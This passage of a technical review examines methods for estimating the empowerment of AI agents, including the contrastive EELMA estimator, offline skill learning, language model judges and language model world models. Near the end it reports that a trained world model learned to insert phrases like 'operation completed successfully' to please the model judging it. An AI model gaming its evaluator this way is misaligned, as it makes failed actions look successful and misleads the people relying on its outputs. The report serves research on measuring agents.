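Another way to avoid the agent's habits is to replace its choices with random ones. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) does this for artificial assistants that try to help a person without knowing the person's goal. In one experiment, a simulated person is trapped on a grid by heavy blocks, which the assistant can move. The assistant samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks.

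Counting distinct final positions works poorly when positions are continuous, because almost every rollout ends somewhere different. So for Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, Du and colleagues ran ten random rollouts from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. This measure can be computed fast enough to use while a person plays. In a study with 20 participants, they landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary assistant and 33% of the time with one that also received the measure as a reward.

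That result shows that a crude substitute for empowerment can be useful, but not that it is accurate. The variance of a position isn't measured in bits, and Du and colleagues warn that their version assumes equal noise in every state. On a website that redirects visitors at random, for example, both counting and variance would give high estimates of empowerment, but the true value is zero. The method also needs more computation as the number of actions grows.

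Random actions on the web reach links that the agent neglects, but they also almost never complete anything that takes knowledge or several correct steps. A random string of eight lowercase letters matches a given password of that form about once in 200 billion attempts. Random rollouts would therefore miss nearly everything behind a login form, even if the agent knows the password.

### Learning skills to find the maximum

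One can also train a set of skills to come as close as possible to potential empowerment, as Ji and colleagues do with fresh rollouts in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. In each episode, one policy first moves to a state that it expects to offer many options. The agent then picks a skill at random and carries it out. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the states that follow, and its success gives an approximate lower bound on potential empowerment.

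This approach finds options that the original agent would not use, but it requires much new experience, and the learned skills may not resemble anything a particular language model agent can do. The experiments used Crafter and simulated robots rather than web pages.

### Estimating the maximum from logs

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment without new rollouts. The method starts with a log of single steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. The log doesn't need to record what the agent was trying to do. The method then uses the log to train 50 skills to lead to futures that are as easy as possible to tell apart.

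First, they have to predict where each skill would lead, even though nobody has ever run it. They use the fact that the future from one state depends on the future from the next:

p_z(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [s⁺ = s] + γ · E[p_z(s⁺ | s′)]

Here z is the skill, s⁺ is the future state, and s′ is the next state in the log. The bracket equals 1 if the future state is the current one and 0 otherwise. The log provides s′, and the model uses s′ to predict everything after it. This technique, called temporal-difference learning, makes the predictions consistent over many steps.

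It can join parts of different runs. Suppose one run goes from page A to page B and stops, while another goes from B to C and stays there. No run goes from A to C, but a skill could follow both steps. With γ = 0.9, the skill's probability of being at C is 0.9 starting from B and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 starting from A.

Next, Garg and colleagues adjust the skills. If two skills lead to similar futures, changing the action of one may separate them and increase the mutual information. A penalty keeps the skills close to the logged actions, since the model's predictions become unreliable for actions the log doesn't cover. The predictions and the skills improve together over a million training steps.

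Finally, they sample futures for each skill and compare how likely each future is under that skill with how likely it is under all 50 on average:

Ê(s) = average of log₂ [ p_z(s⁺ | s) / mean over all skills of p(s⁺ | s) ]

With 50 skills, the empowerment estimate can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. In a continuous space without noise, it would come close to this limit if no two skills passed through exactly the same state, even if their paths were almost identical. A little random noise is therefore added to the actions, so that only clearly different futures count as distinct.

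This could address several of the problems with ordinary transcripts. An agent that nearly always clicks one link has low effective empowerment, but a few recorded clicks on the other links may be enough to train a skill for each. The original agent's goal also matters less. In the corridor, the method learns what a single step does and then replaces the agent's later steps with those of a skill, so the agent's walk to its goal no longer counts as a result of the first step. The method still misses links that no run used.

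#### What the method found

Garg and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, including mazes, the ant with a ball, and a robot arm with a cube. They had no exact values to compare with, so they checked whether the estimates matched their expectations. In a maze, the estimate was highest where corridors met and lower in dead ends. It fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. In the ant task, the estimate fell when the ant kicked the ball away and rose again as the ant returned to it.

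These patterns are plausible, but they can't show whether an estimate of 3 bits should have been 2. Some indirect evidence comes from using the estimates to guide exploration. Across nine combinations of task and dataset, an agent given a bonus for reaching states with high estimates learned better than the basic agent on five and about as well on the other four. The weight of the bonus was tuned separately for each combination.

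The same study adapted EELMA to continuous actions as a baseline. Garg and colleagues don't say which of their four baselines this is, but the one they call CF-Empowerment matches EELMA's main calculation. It predicts the future once from the state and action and once from the state alone, then takes the difference between the two scores. They describe its estimates as reasonable but noisy, capturing only the coarser trends. The other three baselines did worse. One gave nearly its maximum value almost everywhere, and another gave values with practically no upper limit.

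This comparison is weaker evidence against EELMA than it might seem. CF-Empowerment measures the effect of a single logged action under the logged behaviour, while the new method measures the most a set of skills could achieve, so their maps could differ even if both were perfectly accurate. One small movement of an ant's joints is also a poor predictor of where it will be many steps later, whereas one click can take a web agent to a different part of a site.

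#### Why logs of language model agents may be harder

The method still needs varied data. In one dataset, the ant dribbled the ball in most of the runs that passed near it. With a penalty of 0.001 for departing from the log, estimated empowerment was highest around the ball, as expected. With a penalty of 0.01, the ant dribbled under every skill, and estimated empowerment was low there instead. Garg and colleagues found that the penalty generally had to fall within about a tenfold range to give good estimates. They could recognise this error because they knew what the map should look like, but a similar error would be harder to spot on an unfamiliar website.

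Text observations can also hide part of the state. If two agents reach the same login form but only one knows the password, a method that uses only the visible page could join their runs and wrongly count the administration panel as reachable by both.

The skills would also have to change. Garg and colleagues tested the method only on continuous control, not on text. They improve a skill by slightly shifting numerical actions, such as the force on a joint. Changing "click 1534" to "click 1535" is not a slight shift, because it may open an unrelated page, so language model agents would need a different way to search for commands.

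## How does contrastive learning turn transcripts into bits?

EELMA avoids counting by estimating only how much more likely a later observation is after a particular action than on that page in general. Contrastive learning estimates this ratio through a matching task, in which a model receives one moment in a transcript and a batch of later texts and has to pick the text that followed.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the loss for this task, InfoNCE, and used it to learn compact descriptions of speech, images, text and 3D game scenes. Myers and colleagues trained one score that takes a person's action into account and another that ignores it, and showed that the difference between them gives effective empowerment up to a constant. They used this difference as a reward to train assistants. Song and colleagues added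 a text encoder so that the method works on transcripts, and used the difference to measure empowerment.

### From text to 32 numbers

Each training example consists of an observation o, an action a and a later observation o₊ from the same run. A pretrained text encoder converts each text into its own embedding. For the games, Song and colleagues used e5-small-v2, which has 33 million parameters. Web pages need an encoder that accepts longer texts. The 2025 version of the paper names a small one, and the 2026 version names the much larger e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

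A small trainable network then reduces each embedding to 32 numbers. Training can also adjust the text encoder, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* recommends doing this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the encoder's own weights unchanged. In a test on paraphrased Gridworld observations, LoRA gave better estimates than a frozen encoder and needed about 3 MB of extra memory, compared with 382 MB for adjusting the whole encoder. Training collapsed when Song and colleagues adjusted the whole encoder, or even just its last two layers. They think large updates make the matching task too sensitive to which examples share a batch.

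EELMA combines an observation with an action by adding their two lists, number by number. A network called φ turns the sum into a final description of the present, again 32 numbers long. φ also processes the observation without the action. Another network, ψ, produces the description of the future observation. In the games, φ and ψ each have only two layers and fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights, so most of the interpretation of the text has to happen in the text encoder.

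Adding the lists could cause trouble on the web. Because φ is not linear, the effect of "click 1534" can depend on the page, whereas a linear φ would make it change the description by the same amount everywhere. But the model can tell where the click leads only if the page's 32 numbers preserve which link is number 1534, in what may be a very long outline. If they don't, the estimate will tend to be too low.

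### Picking the true future out of a batch

The score for a present and a future is the dot product of their descriptions, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. EELMA computes one score with the action and one without:

f(o, a, o₊) = φ(o, a) · ψ(o₊)

g(o, o₊) = φ(o) · ψ(o₊)

A batch contains K moments, each with its own true future. For any one moment, the other K − 1 futures come from other runs and serve as wrong answers. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The InfoNCE loss is its average surprise at the right answer:

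L = − average of log [ e^f(oᵢ, aᵢ, o₊ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(oᵢ, aᵢ, o₊ⱼ) ]

The loss for g has the same form without the action, and training minimises the sum of the two losses.

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the scores that minimise this loss. Suppose an observer who knows every probability has to say which of the K futures is the true one. If it is number i, that future came from the distribution P(o₊ | o, a), while the others came from the general pool of futures, P(o₊). The probability of seeing this batch is then

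P(o₊ᵢ | o, a) × product of P(o₊ⱼ) over all the other futures

Dividing by the product of P(o₊ⱼ) over all K futures, which is the same whichever future is true, leaves the ratio P(o₊ᵢ | o, a) / P(o₊ᵢ). By Bayes' rule, the observer's probability for future i is its ratio divided by the sum of all K ratios. The model's probabilities have the same form, with e^f in place of the ratio. The loss is therefore lowest when e^f is proportional to the ratio, however many wrong answers there are.

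### Why the pool cancels

This ratio compares a future with the whole pool, but empowerment requires a comparison with what an observer expected on the current page. That is why EELMA needs the score without the action. Leaving aside the unknown factor of proportionality for now, the best scores are

f = log P(o₊ | o, a) − log P(o₊)

g = log P(o₊ | o) − log P(o₊)

Both contain log P(o₊), because both losses take their wrong answers from the same pool. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

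f − g = log [ P(o₊ | o, a) / P(o₊ | o) ]

The method therefore doesn't require knowing how common a page is overall. Averaging f − g over the futures that follow one action gives the state-action score, and averaging it over all runs, steps and sampled futures gives EELMA's estimate of effective empowerment. The scores use natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. EELMA's estimate gives every recorded step equal weight, whereas Myers and colleagues add up the information over an episode and give later steps less weight.

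### A batch of four pages

Suppose an agent on a shop's home page clicks "Printers" or "Lamps" equally often. The pool contains equal numbers of four pages: the printer page, the lamp page, the basket and a help page. After a click on "Printers", the sampled future is the printer page with probability 5/8 and each of the other pages with probability 1/8. After a click on "Lamps", the lamp page has probability 5/8 and each of the others 1/8. An observer who doesn't know which link the agent clicked assigns probability 3/8 each to the printer page and the lamp page, and 1/8 each to the other two.

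The table shows the ideal scores after a click on "Printers", for a batch that contains each page once. The scores use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits.

| Future page | Ratio with the click | Score f | Ratio without the click | Score g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Lamp | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.58 | −1.58 |
| Basket | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
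| Help | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The ratios in each column add up to 4. A model that knows the click therefore gives the printer page a probability of 2.5/4, or 62.5%, and a model that doesn't know it gives 37.5%. Weighting the last column by how often each page follows the click gives

5/8 × 0.74 − 1/8 × 1.58 ≈ 0.26 bits

The score for "Lamps" is the same by symmetry, so the effective empowerment on the home page is 0.26 bits.

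### An offset that the loss does not fix

Adding 1 to all four scores in the f column doubles the corresponding ratios to 5, 1, 1 and 1, and their sum to 8. The model still gives the printer page a probability of 5/8, so its loss does not change. But f − g is now 1 bit higher for every page, so the estimate for the click rises from 0.26 to 1.26 bits. Subtracting 1 from the original scores would also leave the loss unchanged, but the estimate would fall to −0.74 bits.

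The same is true of any amount that depends only on the present. The factor of proportionality that the derivation left aside can differ from one moment to the next, so the scores with the lowest loss are

f = log P(o₊ | o, a) − log P(o₊) + c(o, a)

g = log P(o₊ | o) − log P(o₊) + d(o)

where c and d can be any functions at all. The subtraction removes the pool but leaves c(o, a) − d(o) in the estimate. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, make this point about InfoNCE in general. They conclude that its scores are unsuitable for inserting directly into the formula for mutual information, which is what EELMA's final step does.

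The networks can easily produce such an offset. If one of the 32 numbers ψ outputs is nearly the same for every future, φ can raise all of a moment's scores by changing its own number in that position.

The offset depends on the starting weights and the course of training, because the loss doesn't determine it. To see how large it might be, suppose a table with a separate entry for every score replaces the networks, all entries start at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent. Each update then lowers some of a moment's scores by as much in total as it raises the others, so their average stays at zero. In the shop example, the scores with the click would settle 0.42 bits too high and those without it 0.21 bits too high, which would raise the estimate from 0.26 to 0.47 bits. Real networks share weights between moments, so their offsets don't follow a rule this simple.

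#### Large batches don't remove it

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* acknowledges a leftover bias. The 2026 version writes it as two terms, C₁(o, a) and C₂(o), and states that they vanish as the batch size K goes to infinity. For the raw scores, this doesn't follow from the loss, because adding a constant to all the scores for a given moment leaves the loss unchanged at any batch size.

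A statement similar to the paper's holds for the loss itself. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log K − L is a lower bound on mutual information, and that it gets tighter as K grows. The loss includes a division by the sum over the batch, which cancels any offset. EELMA's final formula subtracts the dot products without this division.

#### The symmetric loss

In the assistant paper, Myers and colleagues also describe the leftover terms as constants, with better reason. Their loss has two symmetric halves. In the first, the model has to pick the future that belongs to a given moment, and in the second, the moment that belongs to a given future. If all the scores for "home page, click Printers" rise by 1 bit, that moment gets twice as much weight as a possible source of every future in the batch, so the second half of the loss changes. Only adding the same amount to every score for every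 moment leaves both halves unchanged.

The remaining error is then the same everywhere. Myers and colleagues note that it can shift the estimate without changing which behaviour maximises it, and that behaviour was all they needed for training. A constant error would also matter little for a monitor that compares actions using one estimator. It would still matter when comparing agents that each have their own estimator, because the constant could differ between them.

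EELMA's printed algorithm contains only the half that picks futures, and it has no penalty to keep the offset near zero. The released code could include the other half or the penalty without the paper mentioning it, so readers would have to check the code to find out what produced the published numbers.

Some results suggest the offset was not large in practice. In the text games, the estimates came close to values that Song and colleagues calculated directly. On WebArena, they trained three estimators from different random starts for each of twelve combinations of model and website, and the standard deviation among the three estimates was between 0.01 and 0.06 bits. But the WebArena check can't detect an error that all three estimators share. In the simplified table, for example, every training run would overestimate by the same 0.21 bits.

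#### A missing temperature

The paper's appendix introduces another problem of scale. The loss there divides each dot product by a number τ, which starts at 1 and decreases during training. This number is also called temperature, but it is unrelated to how randomly the agent chooses its words. The matching task makes the dot product divided by τ approach the logarithm of the ratio, up to the offset, so the dot product alone is only τ times as large as it should be.

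The final formula in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* omits the temperature τ. Taken literally, it would give 0.13 bits for the shop's home page if τ ended at 0.5, even without an offset. The good agreement in the games suggests that the code divides by τ or that τ stayed close to 1. If neither were true, estimators with different final temperatures would give empowerment on different scales.

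### Restoring the scale

The offset can be calculated and removed after training. Suppose e^f equals the correct ratio times an unknown factor C that depends only on the present. Averaging e^f over the pool of futures gives

Σ P(o₊) · C · P(o₊ | o, a) / P(o₊) = C · Σ P(o₊ | o, a) = C

because the probabilities of all possible futures add up to 1. The logarithm of this average is therefore the offset. It is known as the log-mean-exp of the scores, and the corrected score is

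f(o, a, o₊) − log [ average of e^f(o, a, o₊ⱼ) over futures o₊ⱼ from the pool ]

In the shop example, the shifted ratios of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, and the logarithm of 2 is 1 bit, the same amount that was added. The scores from the simplified table need a correction of 0.42 bits with the click and 0.21 bits without it, which brings the estimate back to 0.26 bits.

Subtracting this log-mean-exp is a standard step. *Discriminative Estimators*, a documentation page for the torch-mist software library, describes many estimators of mutual information as a learned score minus a baseline, which for InfoNCE is the log-mean-exp. EELMA would need to apply this step to f and g separately, since their offsets can differ.

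The average should cover as many futures as possible. A page that makes up 0.1% of the pool is absent from 77% of batches with 255 wrong answers. If that page is also a likely result of the action, leaving out its score makes the average too small and the corrected score too high. After training, the average can include every future in the recordings. WebArena's 182 runs of about 18 steps would provide more than 3,000.

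Ryu and colleagues change the training instead. They add an extra answer, the "anchor", which means that none of the futures in the batch is the true one, and include some batches where this answer is correct. The anchor has a fixed weight in the total, so doubling all the other weights now changes the loss. With an anchor weight of 1, the correct ratios in the shop example give the anchor a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the ratios double, that probability falls to 1/(1 + 8), or about 11%.

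In their tests, the anchor gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information. It did not help when they used the same losses to learn representations for other tasks, which may be why the missing scale mattered little in most earlier uses of InfoNCE.

One could also train on the corrected quantity directly, without InfoNCE. Van den Oord and colleagues found that MINE, an estimator of this type, performed as well as InfoNCE on harder prediction tasks but became very unstable when the future was easy to predict, for example when it was one step ahead and overlapped with the present. Consecutive web pages often share most of their text, so training with InfoNCE and correcting the scores afterwards seems safer.

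### A difference of two lower bounds

Correcting the scale doesn't turn the estimate into a guaranteed minimum. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(A; O₊ | O) = I(O, A; O₊) − I(O; O₊)

With corrected scores, the average of f is a lower bound on the first term on the right, and the average of g is a lower bound on the second, apart from sampling error. But the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Suppose the two terms are 5.5 and 5.0 bits, so the true effective empowerment is 0.5. Estimates of 5.3 and 4.6 are both valid lower bounds, and their difference is 0.7. Estimates of 4.9 and 5.0 are also valid, and their difference is −0.1.

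Effective empowerment is often a small difference between two large numbers, because the current page is highly informative about later pages whatever the agent does. If a page's text identifies which of 182 runs it came from, the current page alone provides log₂ 182, or about 7.5 bits, of information about a later page in the same run. A 5% error in that figure would be nearly 0.4 bits. The errors in the two numbers may partly cancel because f and g share the same networks, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

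Subtracting the two InfoNCE bounds, log K − L for each score, would remove the offset but introduce another problem. Such a bound can never exceed log K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. Ryu and colleagues proved a tighter limit. If the true information is D bits, the bound can be at most

D − log₂ [ 1 + (2^D − 1) / K ]

For D = 2, the limit is 1.19 bits with 4 futures and 1.93 with 64. The shortfall grows with D. Suppose the current page carries 7.5 bits about the future, and the page and the action together carry 8. With a batch of 256, the limits are 6.73 and 7.00 bits, so if both bounds reached their limits, the estimate of effective empowerment would be 0.27 bits instead of 0.5. Averaging over all the recorded futures reduces this problem as well.

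### Why an estimate can be negative

True empowerment is never negative. Write P for the distribution of futures after an action, and Q for the distribution expected before anyone knew the action. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

Σ P · log (Q / P) ≤ log Σ P · (Q / P) = log Σ Q ≤ log 1 = 0

Reversing the sign gives Σ P · log (P / Q) ≥ 0, where the left side is the state-action score. This means the correct distribution predicts outcomes at least as well, on average, as any other. Effective empowerment is an average of these scores, so it can't be negative either.

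The value for a single future can be negative, as the table showed. If the agent clicks "Printers" and the sampled future is the lamp page, f − g is −1.58 bits even with a perfect model. A transcript contains only one continuation of each action, so the estimate for one action in one run depends on the few futures that followed it. That estimate can therefore be negative even when nothing is wrong with the estimator.

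An average over many runs can fall below zero if the offset is negative, or if the model predicts worse with the action than without it, for example because similar actions are rare in the training data. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports negative averages for failed login attempts and attributes them to small samples and approximation error. That explanation is reasonable, but the paper also describes the estimate as a lower bound that happens to lie below zero. This would mean that the true value can't be lower than the estimate, which isn't guaranteed because the estimate is a difference of two scores.

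If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, an average of −0.1 bits must be at least 0.1 bits too low, because the true value cannot be negative. The positive estimates come from the same networks and may contain errors of similar size, but these can't be detected from the sign.

### Settings and cost

Song and colleagues used batches of 256 moments. Over 10,000 training steps in the games, EELMA drew about 2.5 million moments from 800 or 1,600 runs, so it used most of them many times and risked memorising them. A page and an action together identify a moment more precisely than the page alone, so memorisation would probably raise f more than g for the true futures and lead EELMA to overestimate empowerment. Training on some runs and computing the average on others would guard against this. The printed algorithm doesn't include such a split, although a comparison on WebArena refers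 to "test trajectories".

The estimator trained in four hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Both versions of the paper report this time, although the later one uses a much larger text encoder for web pages. For WebArena, Song and colleagues say that estimating empowerment adds about 5% to the cost of collecting the rollouts, which an ordinary benchmark would have to collect anyway. They found that the estimates stabilised with roughly half the data, so somewhat fewer rollouts might be enough in similar environments.

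The scale correction would add very little computation. Once the networks have encoded every moment and every future as a vector of 32 numbers, comparing 3,300 moments with 3,300 futures takes about 11 million dot products for each score, which a GPU can calculate in seconds.

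## Can a language model simulate the environment or judge empowerment itself?

EELMA learns the effects of actions from transcripts, so it can't estimate the effect of a button that no agent has pressed. A large language model can often predict what such a button would do, because it was trained on text about shops, administration panels and file systems. Researchers could prompt it to rate empowerment directly, use the probabilities it assigns to text, or have it simulate the results of actions and calculate the mutual information from the simulated results.

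### Asking a model for a score

Song and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model from 2025, to judge empowerment directly in their two text games. They gave it a definition of empowerment and a summary of what had happened in each state. The model had to score each state from 0 to 10 and justify the score in one sentence. An example in the prompt describes a Gridworld state with 15 visits, four different actions and three different next states, and lists some of those actions and next states along with the average reward.

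They report that the scores were 10 to 25 times too high, while EELMA's estimates differed from the directly calculated values by 0.7% to 28%. They conclude that language models can explain the theory of empowerment but can't estimate empowerment accurately without learning from experience. The test doesn't show this, because the prompt didn't specify that the scores should be in bits.

The prompt reserves scores of 9 and 10 for nearly deterministic control of outcomes. But the Tower of Hanoi with four disks has only 81 arrangements, so complete control would give at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. The prompt also lists 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good scores. Direct calculation gave averages of 0.134 bits in Gridworld and 0.295 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. If a judge answered 3.25 for every state, its scores would be about 24 times the calculated average in Gridworld and 11 times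 the average in the Tower of Hanoi, which is close to the reported range.

The judge also had to estimate a different quantity. Its prompt defines empowerment as a maximum over policies, which is potential empowerment, while EELMA and the direct calculation measure effective empowerment. Potential empowerment can't be lower than effective empowerment, so even a correct answer would usually have looked like an overestimate.

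It is also impossible to calculate either quantity from a summary like the one in the example, because the summary shows which actions the agents took and which states followed, but not which action led to which state. With three next states, the mutual information could be anywhere from zero, if the next state didn't depend on the action, to 1.58 bits, if each action reliably led to one state.

Comparing ranks would be fairer, because if the judge gave higher scores to states with more empowerment, researchers could convert its scores to bits using a game where they know the true empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports a rank correlation for EELMA but not for the judge. A model that can run code would probably get the right answer if given the full table of transitions, but only by counting, which fails on web pages.

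A language model judge would be most useful where counting is impossible, for example in ranking two pages of an administration panel by empowerment. It would rely mainly on its training data about such pages rather than on what a particular agent does there, so its ranking would probably reflect potential empowerment more than effective empowerment.

### Using the probabilities that a model assigns to text

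Ellis and colleagues train their code assistant with Empower, a method that uses a language model's probabilities to estimate the programmer's empowerment, not the assistant's. If the next stretch of code is easy to predict, the programmer would reveal little about the finished program by typing it, so the assistant may as well write it, but it should stop where the programmer has a real choice.

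To make a training example, the method takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model reads the text before the cut, and the method finds the longest continuation for which

−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the probability that the model assigns to what the programmer wrote next, and η is a threshold. The left side is the surprisal in bits. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.9. The total surprisal after each token is 0.07, 0.15, 1.15 and 1.30 bits. With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to suggest only the first two tokens.

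A threshold of 0.32 means that the whole suggestion must have a probability above 80%. Surprise adds up across tokens, so a long run of predictable tokens also reaches the threshold. If every token had a probability of 98%, the suggestion would end after ten tokens, even though the programmer has no important choice to make there.

Ellis and colleagues use the entropy of the programmer's next token as an upper limit on empowerment, and estimate that entropy from one sample, the token the programmer wrote. The estimate is right only on average. If one token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the programmer writes the first token and 3.32 bits when they write the second.

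The language model that supplies these probabilities isn't given the programming problem. If it were, it could predict much of the solution, and the assistant would learn to make choices that the method is supposed to leave to the programmer. Without the problem, the model's uncertainty covers the different programs somebody might be writing.

#### What the assistant achieved

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions. The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote these solutions and also simulated the human programmer when they tested the assistants on 554 other problems. Across three assistant models, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning.

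They also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, comparing Empower with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

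People may have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted them less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. In the simulated tests, Empower also beat models fine-tuned to suggest a fixed 10 or 20 tokens, but the human study didn't include such a comparison.

Ellis and colleagues also set the threshold η much higher for the human participants (4, after a pilot study) than in the simulation (0.32). With η = 4, a suggestion can continue until its probability falls to one in sixteen, so it can include three fifty-fifty choices in a row. The assistant that people liked therefore left fewer choices to them than the one in the simulation would have.

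#### From a programmer to a web agent

For a web agent, the same calculation would measure only how unpredictable its clicks are. It would give 2 bits on a page with four equally popular links even if all of them were broken. To measure influence, a language model would have to assign a probability to a later page twice, once with the action in its prompt and once without:

log₂ p(later page | current page, action) − log₂ p(later page | current page)

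EELMA approximates this difference with its two scores. A language model's probabilities already sum to 1, so this version has no unknown offset, but any errors accumulate over the whole page. If the model's error differs between the two prompts by an average of 0.001 bits per token, the result shifts by about 4 bits on a page of 4,096 tokens. That is twice the empowerment of an agent that uses four working links equally often.

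### Simulating the results of actions

A world model predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. With a language model in this role, an estimate for one page would take four steps:

1. Propose actions. For effective empowerment, run the agent on the same page many times and record how often it chooses each action. For potential empowerment, list the commands that the page allows.
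2. Predict the outcome of each action several times. To look further ahead, let the agent read the predicted page and act again.
3. Merge predictions that describe the same outcome in different words.
4. Calculate the mutual information between actions and merged outcomes, or run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the maximum.

Using a language model as a world model resembles branching from a saved state, except that the model's predictions replace the real website. An experimenter could try the link that deletes every customer record without deleting any real records. Every simulated step needs one call for the agent and another for the world model, so simulation doesn't save model calls.

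The merging step can determine the whole result. Without it, pages that differ only in wording count as different outcomes, which inflates the estimate just as differing timestamps inflate a count. If merging is so broad that every result becomes "a product page", the estimate is zero.

The predictions also have to be as random as the real environment. Suppose a broken site sends every click to one of four pages at random, so the agent has no empowerment. If a world model always predicts the same plausible page for a given link, and its predictions across the links cover all four pages, the estimate will be 2 bits instead of zero. Generating more predictions won't help if the model keeps repeating the same one for each link.

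As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of an agent's empowerment that uses a language model to simulate the agent's environment. The available evidence is about whether a language model's predictions of the environment would be good enough to do this.

#### How well models predict text and web pages

In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues asked whether language models could simulate text games. The same year, Gu and colleagues proposed WebDreamer, a web agent that plans by using a language model to predict what its actions would do. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues noted that most earlier tests covered single predictions, and also tested whether simulations stay accurate over many steps.

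They used household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They gave some models only instructions and three examples, and fine-tuned two smaller models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions for each environment. The first two columns of the table show how often the models predicted the next observation exactly.

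| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | single step only |

Li and colleagues measured the consistency ratio by letting agents complete tasks inside the simulation and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' usual success rate in the real environment. In WebShop, GPT-4o normally succeeded in 29% of tasks, but its replayed actions succeeded in only 17%. The main difficulty was predicting search results. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

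This suggests starting each simulation from a real page in a transcript and looking only a few steps ahead. But the ratio measures only whether a chosen sequence of actions works, while an empowerment estimate also depends on what would happen after actions the agent didn't choose. A simulation could predict the successful path correctly and still be wrong about every other link on the page.

Predictions are also less reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. Li and colleagues trained their simulators on GPT-4o's actions, and weaker agents, which act differently, had lower ratios. In SciWorld, training a simulator on the same total number of runs from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Estimating potential empowerment requires predictions for actions that agents rarely take, and a simulator trained on one agent's transcripts would be least reliable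 for those actions.

Imperfect simulations can still help with actions that can't be undone. In WebShop, checking out ends the task. When agents simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the simulation predicted success, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 65% with up to four.

A newer benchmark, from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), covers environments closer to those of current agents. The team trained two world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with websites, phones, terminals and other software. It then tested these and 14 other models on 2,170 single predictions, each made from the real history up to that point. Another language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it from 0 to 100 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

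The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall average, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. The best scores were 70.1 for tool calls, 54.7 for web pages (by Claude Opus 4.8) and only 37.8 for search results. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions. These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The scores aren't percentages of correct predictions and don't translate into an error in bits. For instance, the scoring accepts any plausible timestamp, which is fine for estimating empowerment because the exact time doesn't matter. It also accepts plausible contents for files that existed before the agent started, but an agent that opens a file containing a password needs the actual password.

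*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports that its world model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" because another model judged its predictions during training. A simulator that does this could inflate empowerment estimates by making failed actions look as if they had worked. Qwen's researchers took several measures against the problem, including automatic checks for some predictions.

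#### When errors accumulate

In a simulation of several steps, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) points out that a simulator that reads all of its own earlier predictions also keeps reading every earlier mistake. The alternative is to carry forward only a compact description of the state. The error in that description then satisfies

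error at the next step ≤ L × current error + new error

where L measures how strongly an existing error carries over. If L is 0.5 and each step adds at most 0.1, an error that starts below 0.2 never rises above it. If L is more than 1, the limit grows at every step. For a simulator that reads both the description and its earlier predictions, the limit includes the factor (1 + L)ᵐ⁻¹ at step m, where L now measures how strongly earlier predictions affect the next one. With L = 0.1, this factor is about 6 by step 20. These formulas limit how large the error can be, and the actual error may be much smaller.

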